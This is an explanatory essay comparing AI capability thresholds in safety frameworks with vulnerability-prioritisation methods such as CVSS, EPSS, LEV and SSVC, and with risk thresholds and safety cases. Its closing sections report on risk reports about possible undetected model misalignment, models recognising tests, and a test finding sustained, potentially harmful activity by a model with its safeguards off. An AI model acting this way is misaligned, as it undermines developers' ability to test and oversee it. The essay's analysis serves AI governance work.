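Audit and coordination both work better if everyone uses the same threshold. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to identify floors, meaning minimum thresholds with a shared way of measuring them, which any company could make stricter. They started from the wording of frameworks published between April 2025 and April 2026.

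| Risk | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| Biological weapons (lower level) | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | Enough help to people with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale | High: meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 |
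| Automated AI research | Double the normal rate of progress, plausibly because of automation | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Automated research was the easiest to translate. Anthropic's threshold describes a year at double pace, and OpenAI's describes "several months" at five times the pace. Anterola and colleagues compared them by the extra progress each implies. A year at double pace yields 24 months' progress, 12 more than normal. Three months at five times the pace yields 15 months' progress, also 12 more than normal. The two thresholds therefore match if "several" means three.

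The algebra gives the same answer. Suppose ability grows exponentially, at a normal rate of r₀ a year. At a faster rate r, it gets ahead of the trend by a factor of e^((r − r₀) × time):

- Anthropic: r = 2r₀ for one year, so the factor is e^(r₀)
- OpenAI: r = 5r₀ for m months, so the factor is e^(4r₀ × m/12) = e^(r₀ × m/3)

The factors are equal when m = 3, and a model with linear growth gives the same result. Anterola and colleagues chose the OpenAI version as the floor because reaching it takes a more capable model, so all three companies have in effect already accepted it. They proposed measuring progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. A company crosses the floor if, for at least three months, its models' scores rise at least five times as fast as the earlier trend.

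They tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It scored 161, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier. That is a pace of 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the normal pace of 16.4, which they took from two older Claude models. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach the floor.

The result of 2.66 is below the floor of 5 but above the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold. It shows how much acceleration a common floor can miss, since a company could progress at twice its previous pace for years without reaching the floor. The result doesn't prove that Anthropic crossed its threshold, which also depends on whether automation caused the acceleration. The calculation is sensitive to the baseline, which in this example is a line through two points.

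For cyberattacks, the lowest floor is a result on TLO, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while none of the earlier models in the comparison had ever done so. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview. Under the proposed floor, both models would have triggered safeguards.

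Anterola and colleagues required the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run wouldn't decide the result. But the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose doesn't prevent this, because its lower end is above zero after a single success (about 0.25% for one success in ten). Bad luck can also decide the result, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts.

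Anterola and colleagues also estimated harm in dollars by multiplying the yearly number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success. For ransomware against large companies, they assumed that AI adds 5,000 attempts a year, that 60% succeed and that each success costs $4 million, which comes to $12 billion. Across ten kinds of attack, the total for a publicly available model like Mythos Preview was $67.9 billion a year. Safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to bring that below $1 billion. Most of the inputs are guesses, as the researchers state. On the same assumptions, a model that never completes the simulated attack still adds $49.9 billion, mainly through phishing and other simple crime. The floor therefore marks a change in what models can do, not the point where harm becomes large, and the researchers don't base it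 on the dollar figures.

They couldn't set a floor for biological weapons. The three companies use similar words for the lower level, but no available test is hard enough for current models, accepted across companies and broad enough to cover an attack from planning to release. There have also been too few real attacks to check any estimate against.

| Risk | Proposed floor | Evidence an auditor would need |
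|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Progress at five times the trend for three months | Scores from consistent benchmarks and settings; the dates when models became available inside the company, since it could delay a release to stay under the line; signs that automation caused the change |
| Cyberattacks | Any complete run of the simulated attack | Results with the budget, software and number of attempts fixed beforehand; for claims about restricted access, the failure rates of identity checks, monitoring and jailbreak defences, and the security of the weights |
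| Biological weapons | None yet; for example, a doubled chance of success that comes from the hardest practical steps | Experts' estimates for each step, with ranges of uncertainty, which nobody has yet published in the form required |

Nobody can currently enforce these shared minimums. California, for example, can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, but not one that falls below a shared minimum.

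### The same case in software security

Software security already has a common scale, CVSS. A vendor can publish a score, the payment-card council can set its cutoff at 4.0 and Cyber Essentials can set its own at 7, all without negotiating what the numbers mean. A customer can put the same number in a contract with an overseas supplier. Scoring also takes little enough work that assessors have applied the scale to well over 100,000 flaws.

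The score is most useful when people know little else about a flaw. A flaw can enter KEV only after somebody has exploited it, but an assessor can work out a base score from a description on the day of publication. A small company with no security analysts can use that score to patch a flaw rated 9.8 before one rated 5.3. This is a sensible default, as long as the company changes the order when it gets better information.

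### A precise line and a vague measurement

Critics object that a number or a named level can look far more exact than the measurement behind it. In a discussion of the post *RSPs are pauses done right*, one commenter warned that concrete demands without robust tests would make people "feel more secure than is warranted". The post's author replied that concrete tests of models' abilities already existed. Such tests did exist, but Anthropic later found its preset levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. According to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high nine months later, after a randomised trial. The wording of a threshold can also be vague. In April 2026 Anthropic conceded that its upper threshold for biological weapons, read literally,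 already covered many models, and it has since rewritten that threshold.

Defenders can answer that without the rough line, people with a stake in the release would make the decision. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is easier to enforce than an instruction to drive sensibly, even though driving does not become dangerous at exactly 51. The rough line worked in the ASL-3 case, since Anthropic added protections while the evidence was still unclear. A written line also lets outsiders see when a company retreats from it, as they could when Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause. This is a good argument for having a line, but a weaker one for attaching drastic and automatic consequences to it. Karnofsky himself now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he once believed.

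Whether a rough line beats discretion depends on facts, and CVSS offers a long record on several of them:

- Assessors who look at the same flaw or model have to reach the same level most of the time. Otherwise an auditor can't tell a broken rule from a difference of opinion, and competitors who share a cutoff don't share a standard.
- Items above the cutoff have to cause harm more often than items below it, and cheap tests have to give roughly the same answer as the expensive ones they replace.
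- A rating has to stay accurate long enough for people to act on it, or someone has to update it when the facts change.
- The mistakes that a fixed line causes have to cost less than the mistakes people would make without one, including those they make under pressure to release.

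## The case for gating on the estimated probability of harm

A severity score leaves out the chance that an event will happen. People who want gates to use probabilities would multiply that chance by the damage the event could do. Suppose one flaw has a 0.1% chance of costing a company $1 million, while another has a 30% chance of costing it $200,000. The expected losses are $1,000 and $60,000, so the company should fix the second flaw first, even though it would do less damage.

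Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision* makes the argument by comparing a 9.8 flaw that nobody exploits with a 7.2 flaw that attackers are currently using. Real cases look similar. CVE-2023-29373, in a Microsoft database driver, can let an attacker run code remotely, which usually earns a High or Critical score. Yet its estimated chance of exploitation within 30 days peaked at 8% in the monthly figures that Mell and Spring (2025) collected from June 2023 to January 2025 for *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*. In the reverse case, Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160) let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from the memory of web servers, and they were using it within days. CVSS version 2 scored it 5.0, or Medium, largely because attackers could not use it to alter data or shut down the server. Version 3 gives it 7.5.

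### How EPSS estimates exploitation

The estimate for the Microsoft flaw comes from EPSS, whose developers train it on records of attacks. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes version 3. Four organisations supplied data from intrusion detectors and from honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers. The data ran from July 2016 to December 2022 and contained 6.4 million observations, each recording a day on which a sensor detected an attempt to exploit a particular CVE. Attackers had tried to exploit 12,243 CVEs, or 6.4% of the 192,035 published by then.

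The model predicts such attempts from 1,477 facts about each flaw:

| Kind of input | Number of inputs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 1,096 | Microsoft, Google, Oracle |
| Type of programming weakness | 188 | Cross-site scripting |
| Keywords in the description | 147 | "Code execution", "denial of service" |
| References | 17 | Links to patches, advisories or exploits |
| CVSS answers | 15 | Attack Vector, User Interaction |
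| Attack and scanning tools that include the flaw | 4 | Nuclei |
| Public exploit code | 3 | Exploit-DB, GitHub, Metasploit |
| Presence on watchlists | 3 | KEV |
| Social media | 3 | Mentions on Twitter over 7, 30 and 90 days |
| Age | 1 | Days since publication |

EPSS includes CVSS answers among its inputs, so an assessor's mistake can carry over into its estimates. For 73,327 older flaws that had only version 2 answers, Jacobs and colleagues used a neural network to estimate the version 3 answers. In tests, the network got all of a flaw's answers right about 75% of the time.

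EPSS combines the inputs with gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts flaws by a series of simple questions, such as whether exploit code is public and whether the vendor is Microsoft, and gives each resulting group a number. Training starts with a rough estimate for every flaw. The program then builds a small tree that corrects some of the errors, a further tree that corrects some of the remaining errors, and so on. In the usual version of the method, the corrections add up to a total t, which a formula converts into a probability:

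- Probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t))

A total of −3 gives a probability of 4.7%. If another tree adds 1 because someone has published exploit code, the total becomes −2 and the probability rises to 11.9%. EPSS can account for combinations of features this way. For example, exploit code might matter a lot for a widely used web server and hardly at all for an obscure program.

A score of 0.05 means a 5% chance that sensors somewhere in the world will record an attempt to exploit the vulnerability in the next 30 days, whether or not the attempt succeeds. It is not the chance that attackers will hit a particular company. The scores also don't measure the damage an attack would do, so a company still needs some measure of severity. The daily updates let a score rise when exploit code appears.

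### Five versions and a moving cutoff

| Version | Release | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021 | A logistic regression with 16 inputs, simple enough for a spreadsheet; estimated the chance of exploitation in the first year after publication |
| 2 | 2022 | Boosted trees with 1,164 inputs; central daily scoring; a 30-day target |
| 3 | March 2023 | 1,477 inputs and more sources of attack data |
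| 4 | March 2025 | Data on malware and attacks detected on individual machines; mentions from hundreds of websites |
| 5 | June 2026 | Better recognition of exploit code; refined calibration |

Security teams asked for the 30-day target because they plan patches for the coming month or so, and a one-year forecast was little help. With central scoring, however, companies could no longer use the spreadsheet to score undisclosed flaws.

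Version 5 of EPSS scores more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security, which maintains the model, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that version 5 ranked exploited flaws 23% better than version 4 on the same data. The company also refined the calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual rate of exploitation attempts. If the scores are well calibrated, attackers will try to exploit about 50 of 1,000 flaws with a score of 5% in the following month.

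Organisations that use EPSS still tend to choose a cutoff. FIRST counts flaws with scores above 10%, along with those in KEV, as the ones that pose a practical risk, SecurityBrief reported. But the meaning of a cutoff can change with the model. When version 4 added malware data, the amount of patching that a given cutoff required changed, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS*. On 15 June 2026, the day version 5 came out, one flaw's score rose from 0.04% to 0.71%, according to cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*, and another's fell from 4.84% to 1.06%, according to cvelogic's *CVE-2026-9513*. A company with a 2% cutoff would have dropped the second flaw from its urgent list that day. The new model probably caused both changes, though the score histories don't include a reason.

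### NIST's estimate of past exploitation

The developers of EPSS keep the sensors' records of past attacks out of the model's inputs. When they tried including these records, the model relied on them so heavily that it gave very low scores to every flaw with no recorded attack. Version 3 did use a flaw's presence in KEV as an input, but a flaw that attackers have already used can still have a low score. FIRST therefore tells users that evidence of exploitation should override the EPSS score.

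Mell and Spring, writing for NIST and CISA in May 2025, proposed a metric to help with this. Their Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) metric estimates the probability that someone has already observed exploitation of a flaw. It divides the time since the flaw's first EPSS score into 30-day windows and takes the score from the first day of each:

- LEV ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁ × d₁/30) × (1 − p₂ × d₂/30) × …]

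Here p is the EPSS score for a window and d is the window's length in days, which is 30 for all but the last. Each bracket is the chance of no observed exploitation in one window. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance of no observed exploitation in any window, and subtracting that product from 1 gives the chance of observed exploitation in at least one.

Suppose a flaw scored 0.10 and 0.20 in two full windows, then 0.10 at the start of a third window that is only 15 days old. The third score counts for half, or 0.05, so LEV is 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95. That is about 0.32, which is higher than any of the three scores.

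The effect grows over time. Mell and Spring followed CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a WordPress plugin, through 20 windows up to December 2024. Its EPSS score peaked at 0.16 and was 0.08 at the start of the last window, below FIRST's 10% threshold, but its LEV was 0.70. They suggest that companies use the highest of three numbers: the EPSS score, the LEV and, for flaws in KEV, 1.0. A company that followed this advice would treat the flaw as urgent.

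Mell and Spring call LEV a lower bound because attackers who have already used a flaw are likely to use it again, which makes later exploitation more probable than EPSS assumes. But LEV is a lower bound only if the EPSS scores aren't too high. Twenty monthly scores of 5% give a LEV of 64%, but if the true monthly chance were 2.5%, the correct figure would be 40%. Mell and Spring acknowledge that the metric's margin of error is unknown and ask companies for the attack data needed to test it.

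The LEV metric is more useful for estimating how many flaws have been exploited than for identifying which ones. For 66,125 CVEs with a full history of version 3 scores, it implied that attackers had exploited at least 1,006, or 1.5%. But a list of every flaw with a LEV above 0.1 would have missed more than 40% of the flaws in KEV. This is because so many flaws have a tiny probability of exploitation that some of them are bound to be exploited.

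### Risk thresholds for AI

The corresponding idea in AI is a risk threshold, a limit on how likely and how severe the harm from a model may be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, made the first full case for applying such limits to the most capable models. For example, a threshold might require that a model raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of damage by no more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold, by contrast, does not state how much risk is acceptable.

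Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. Britain's nuclear regulator regards a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues think AI risk estimates are too unreliable to control releases directly. They recommend that developers choose an acceptable level of risk and model how an AI's capabilities could lead to harm. Developers would then set capability thresholds at the point where the risk would exceed that level, and use the same calculation to work out how strong the safeguards have to be.

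An invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a regulator lets a model add no more than $100 million a year to expected losses from one kind of cyberattack. Criminals make 200 attempts a year, 10% succeed without the model, and each success costs $10 million. If p is the success rate with the model, and the number of attempts stays the same, then:

- Added loss = 200 × $10 million × (p − 0.10)

The added loss reaches $100 million when p is 0.15. The capability threshold is therefore the test result that indicates a 15% success rate for attackers who use the model. Safeguards that kept 80% of those attackers from using the model would cut the added loss to a fifth, so the developer could allow p to be as high as 0.35.

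This method gives companies a reason for setting a threshold at a particular level, which they otherwise do by intuition. Koessler and colleagues add that it would help developers spend safety money consistently and make it harder for them to change how much risk they accept to suit a release. It also keeps developers from committing to a particular safeguard too early, since they can use any measure that brings the risk below the limit.

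Koessler and colleagues also list drawbacks of risk thresholds. A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Someone must also decide how to weigh benefits against harms, how much safeguards may cost and how to treat uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limits. They think risk thresholds should inform decisions and help to set capability thresholds, but that neither the decisions nor the capability thresholds should depend on a risk estimate alone.

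The hardest step is turning a test result into a success rate. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) attempted this for nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks*, and explained their method in a forum post, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. They define an attack scenario, break it into factors such as the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, and estimate each factor for attackers without AI. They then show experts a model's benchmark results and ask how much such a model would change each factor. Finally, they combine the answers to estimate the probability that yearly damage will exceed a certain amount.

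### Building a network of probabilities

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, want this kind of model to replace much of the wording in companies' cyber thresholds. They reviewed the 2025 versions of the frameworks and made five criticisms:

- Companies concentrate on new and spectacular attacks, such as the automated takeover of a fully patched network, and may miss gradual improvements in common ones such as phishing.
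- They treat a model as risky above the line and safe below it, with no probabilities.
- Words such as "meaningful" and "significant" leave room for interpretation.
- Many companies compare a new model with existing AI models instead of with a world without AI. If each model raised attackers' success by 10% over the last, seven releases would nearly double it without any single large step.
- The frameworks often don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert.

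A few companies did use numerical thresholds. Magic, an AI developer, set one threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. A 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework proposed a threshold at a doubling of productivity on key cyber tasks, but the company later removed it.

Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which consist of nodes and arrows. Each node is an uncertain quantity with a few possible states, and the arrows show which nodes influence which. A node with no incoming arrows needs a starting probability for each state. Every other node needs a table that gives its probabilities for each combination of states of the nodes that feed into it. These probabilities can come from tests, incident records, published studies or experts. When someone enters new evidence at one node, the software recalculates the probabilities at the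 others.

Analysts can treat an expert's opinion as a number of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of an attack at 20% and the analysts give that view the weight of 10 cases. It then counts as 2 successes in 10. If they observe 16 successes in 40 real cases, the combined estimate is 18 in 50, or 36%. With a weight of 100 cases, the estimate would be 36 in 140, or about 26%, so the analysts also have to judge how much weight to give the expert.

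Jackson and colleagues' main example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal information or infect a device. The example links the quality of AI-written text and the strength of email filters to whether an employee opens a malicious email. The small network below is an invented version with a click as the outcome. All its numbers are made up except the two click rates, which come from an experiment they cite, in which people clicked on 54% of AI-generated personalised messages and 12% of traditional ones.

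- Quality: 30% of phishing messages are expert-level and 70% are ordinary.
- Filter: it misses 40% of expert-level messages and 10% of ordinary ones.
- Click: employees click on 54% of the expert-level messages that get through and 12% of the ordinary ones.

The chance that a message leads to a click is:

- 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.54 + 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.0648 + 0.0084 = 0.0732, or 7.3%

An investigator can also run the calculation backwards to find the most likely cause of an incident. If an employee has clicked, the chance that the message was expert-level is 0.0648 ÷ 0.0732, or 89%, up from 30% before anyone knew about the click.

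Suppose a new model then makes expert-level messages more common:

| Situation | Expert-level share | Filter misses at expert level | Chance of a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 40% | 7.3% |
| After the new model | 60% | 40% | 13.4% |
| New model and better filter | 60% | 10% | 3.7% |

If the limit were 10%, the new model would exceed it, and a good enough filter would bring the risk back below it. A capability threshold would give the same result with or without the filter.

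Even with the network, someone has to decide what probability of harm should stop a release. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the last node could have states such as Low, Medium, High and Intolerable, in which case the decision is about the probability of Intolerable. They accept that this is a choice for society. They also found no standard way to turn test results into the probabilities a network needs. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a member of the team said its main limitation was probably its reliance on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Some experts had objected that the benchmark task they saw had little to do with the attack step they were estimating.

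### Estimating events that have hardly ever happened

Sensors record attacks on about 12,000 different CVEs every month, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. The developers of EPSS can learn from those attacks and check each forecast against what happened over the next 30 days. No model of catastrophic AI misuse has this advantage, because there is almost no record of such misuse, and waiting for one would mean allowing the harm the gate is meant to prevent.

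Years without a catastrophe don't help much to estimate its probability either. Ten such years would be 90% likely if the yearly chance were 1%, and 99.9% likely if it were 0.01%, so they barely distinguish between two estimates that differ by a factor of 100. A figure such as "0.3% a year" could look more exact than it is, just as a fixed level can.

Supporters reply that a developer that releases a model accepts some risk whether or not it writes down a number, and that an explicit estimate at least gives critics something to dispute. If a network splits the estimate into parts, critics can dispute each part separately. Nobody can observe the yearly rate of AI-assisted catastrophes, but researchers can measure how often people click on AI-written messages and how many of those messages a filter stops. Two experts who disagree about the total risk can use the network to see whether they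 differ over the number of attackers, the chance of success or the damage.

Jackson and colleagues note that other fields use Bayesian networks with little data, for example to model ship collisions and chains of accidents at chemical plants. These examples are encouraging, but AI misuse differs from accidents because attackers deliberately look for ways around safety measures. Their behaviour can make last year's probabilities wrong, so a network for AI misuse would need more frequent revision. Jackson and colleagues warn that keeping a network up to date takes dedicated research effort.

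The reply makes a good case for publishing the estimates, but a weaker one for using them to decide releases automatically. In the phishing example, the new model's estimated chance of a click was 13.4%, above the 10% limit. If the developer assumed that the filter missed 20% of expert-level messages instead of 40%, the estimate would fall to 7.0% and the model would pass. One uncertain input can reverse the decision, just as the answer on User Interaction can move a flaw across a CVSS cutoff. If the 20% assumption were published, an outsider could at least ask the developer to test the filter.

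## The case for decision trees and reasoned judgement

Someone given a severity score or an estimated probability still has to decide what to do about it. Supporters of decision trees want to build the method around that decision, with people answering a few explicit questions about the case to arrive at an action. They want the questions to be about the case because a flaw that a hospital should fix tonight may be able to wait a month on a hobbyist's website. Safety cases take a similar approach to AI. A model's skill in biology may be unacceptable in a public chatbot but acceptable in a version for vetted researchers, and a developer can argue for the researchers' version alone.

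### The critique of CVSS

Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute critiqued CVSS in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018). Spring, Hatleback and colleagues returned to the subject in a journal article, *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021). The blogger tmart234 (2022), in *Cybersecurity Risk*, summarizes the 2018 paper's complaints that CVSS ignores both the technical and human setting of a flaw and whether lives or property are at stake, and that its scores are inconsistent or bunched together.

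The paper also questioned the formula. An assessor rates damage to confidentiality as None, Low or High. These ratings rank the damage but don't measure how much worse High is than Low. The formula replaces them with 0, 0.22 and 0.56 and multiplies, as if High were about two and a half times as bad as Low. Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, object that the body behind CVSS has never justified this, formally or with data. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, a later NIST study by Mell, Spring and colleagues, answers only part of this objection.

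Spring and colleagues add that the severity bands overlap. Given that FIRST accepts an error of half a point, Spring and colleagues calculate that if the errors follow a bell curve, a vulnerability scored 8.9 has a 60% chance of being High and a 40% chance of being Critical. With a typical error of 0.2 points, which is closer to what NIST found, the chance of it being Critical would be about 30%.

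Some practitioners blame CVSS's users instead. One subscriber to a January 2019 mailing-list thread, *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, replied that government staff were using the score "in a vacuum", which was "a vulnerability management 101 problem" and not the fault of CVSS. Spring and colleagues convincingly answer that the US government and the payment-card industry wrote this misuse into their own rules, and that CVSS makes it easy by treating context as optional.

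*CVSS is dead to us*, a blog post by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes a disagreement over a flaw in curl, a common tool for transferring data. Curl's maintainers rated the flaw Low because an attack needed special circumstances, but CISA scored it 9.1. FIRST tells assessors to assume the vulnerable configuration, which may explain part of the gap.

### How CISA's decision tree works

According to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, the Software Engineering Institute and CISA created SSVC in 2019, and CISA developed its own decision tree in 2020. Spring and colleagues write that "decisions are not numbers," so SSVC uses words for both its questions and its results. They rejected statistical models, including Bayesian networks, because numbers are most useful when people have data and agree on how to measure, and in 2021 they thought vulnerability management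 had neither. EPSS now has far more data, and they had already suggested that a high enough EPSS score could count as evidence of exploitation.

An analyst who follows the guide that CISA (2022) published makes four judgements:

- **Exploitation** is Active if reliable evidence shows that attackers have used the flaw. It is Public PoC (proof of concept) if attack code is public or the method is well known, and None otherwise.
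- **Automatable** is Yes if an attacker could reliably automate finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. One effective barrier, such as a login, usually makes the answer No, unless another common flaw gets around it.
- **Technical impact** is Total if the attacker gains full control of the software or sees all the information on the system. Otherwise it is Partial.
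- **Mission and well-being** is High if the software directly provides an essential function, or if an attack could do irreversible harm such as killing several people. It is Low if the software matters little to the organisation's mission and an attack would barely affect anyone's well-being. Everything in between is Medium.

CISA doesn't allow "unknown" as an answer. The analyst has to choose the most reasonable assumption from past events. The four answers then determine the action:

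| Exploitation | Automatable | Technical impact | Low mission and well-being | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Partial | Track | Track | Track |
| None | No | Total | Track | Track | Track* |
| None | Yes | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| None | Yes | Total | Track | Track | Attend |
| Public PoC | No | Partial | Track | Track | Track* |
| Public PoC | No | Total | Track | Track* | Attend |
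| Public PoC | Yes | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| Public PoC | Yes | Total | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Active | No | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| Active | No | Total | Track | Attend | Act |
| Active | Yes | Partial | Attend | Attend | Act |
| Active | Yes | Total | Attend | Act | Act |

Track means that the organisation fixes the flaw on its normal schedule. Track* has the same schedule but calls for closer monitoring. Under Attend, supervisors get involved and the organisation fixes the flaw faster. Under Act, senior leaders get involved and the organisation fixes it as soon as possible. Half of the 36 combinations lead to Track and only four lead to Act, all four of which involve active exploitation. A flaw that scores 9.8 under CVSS can therefore be rated Track if nobody has exploited it and the organisation has little at stake.

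### One flaw in two organisations

CVE-2019-9042 is a flaw in Sitemagic, a program for running websites. Someone with an account can upload a file that runs any code if the administrator hasn't set a filter on file types. NVD scored it 7.2, so under Cyber Essentials every certified organisation would have 14 days to install an update for it.

Spring and colleagues tested an early version of SSVC on this flaw, using a fictional shop as the setting. Most of their analysts rated exploitation as active and technical impact as total. An attacker needs a login, so the flaw is not automatable under CISA's definitions. The shop sells many products only through its website. If those sales are an essential function, the shop's mission rating is High and the result is Act. A walking club that uses Sitemagic only to show photographs would have a Low rating, and its result could be Track.

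The shop's result is open to dispute. The evidence of exploitation was a link to attack code, which might count only as Public PoC. Most of the analysts thought an attack would cripple support for the shop's essential functions without stopping the functions themselves, which is closest to a Medium rating in CISA's tree. Using either rating would turn Act into Attend, and using both would produce Track*. The tree that Spring and colleagues tested gave an even milder result: a fix on the normal schedule. That tree included a question about how exposed the system was, and only two members of the shop's staff could log in.

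A single answer can therefore change the action, as it can with CVSS. But the shop's owner is well placed to judge whether the business could survive without the website, and can correct an analyst who gets it wrong. The drawback of adapting the questions to each organisation is that organisations no longer share a scale. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) also found in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* that SSVC often gives different results from CVSS and EPSS for the same flaws.

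SSVC does not cover the danger of installing the fix, which matters for the hospital's patching agent. Spring and colleagues deliberately left that out, and CISA records how hard a fix is without letting it change the priority. The hospital could add a question of its own. A very small tree for the agent might have three outcomes:

- If attackers are using the flaw and the agent can undo the update, it installs the update now.
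- If attackers are using the flaw and the agent can't undo the update, it calls the engineer on duty.
- If there is no sign that attackers are using the flaw, the agent leaves it for the weekly review.

This settles which danger takes priority without putting both on one scale.

### Safety cases and risk reports

A tree this small can't cover all the questions a whole AI model raises. Developers can instead write a safety case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. A developer might argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had one, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A capability threshold addresses only the first argument, so once a model has crossed it, the developer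 has to argue from the safeguards or the model's behaviour.

Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 before its policy required it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions (those that go against the developer's intentions) was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR.

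The eight claims about misalignment in the August 2026 Risk Report support one another. Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. It bases this on its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, the way it trained the current models, and tests of how they behave. It separately claims that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such a model does exist.

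That second claim would be poor reassurance by itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance of having a dangerous model and the safeguards would stop such a model 60% of the time. The chance of having a dangerous model that the safeguards don't stop is then 0.8%. If the first figure were 20%, that chance would be 8%. Because the argument is written down, a critic can see how much depends on the first claim. Anthropic itself lists reasons to doubt that claim, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

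### Evidence that a threshold would miss

The August report also disclosed that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This would not affect a capability test, which measures what a model can do with or without filters, but it matters a great deal to an argument that relies on those filters.

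In another example, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with its normal safeguards off and its internet access on, and reported sustained and potentially harmful activity. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a gate based only on its thresholds would not have covered this result. The risk report counted it as evidence about misalignment.

The evidence in the section on automated research falls almost exactly on a threshold. Anthropic's public report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the version it showed to METR, where its central estimate was just under 2 and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was also less confident than before because its models had begun to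 do too well on its task-based tests for the tests to measure further progress.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Under a fixed threshold, the whole decision would depend on whether 1.97 was really 2.01. Instead, METR could dispute the measurement and still accept the conclusion about risk. The threshold still mattered because, under Anthropic's policy, crossing it can trigger a mandatory outside review.

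### Whether judgement can withstand commercial pressure

A company that is free to weigh all the evidence can also give more weight to whatever favours a release. Karnofsky described the pressure at Anthropic to find that models had not reached a level, and such pressure can influence a long argument at more points than a test score. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the February 2026 rewrite made flexibility its basic principle and broke promises people had relied on.

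Stelling and colleagues found similar freedom across the industry. They scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and seven scored zero for internal audit. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests, but an auditor would have little to check a company against.

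Supporters of reasoned judgement reply that a company has to publish its reasons, which others can then attack. METR, for example, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* for February 2026 that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic planned changes to the report, but METR (2026) kept its verdict in an updated review. Mowshowitz, who had doubted that the reports would be useful, changed his mind in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he credits the company with revealing alarming facts that it could have kept to itself.

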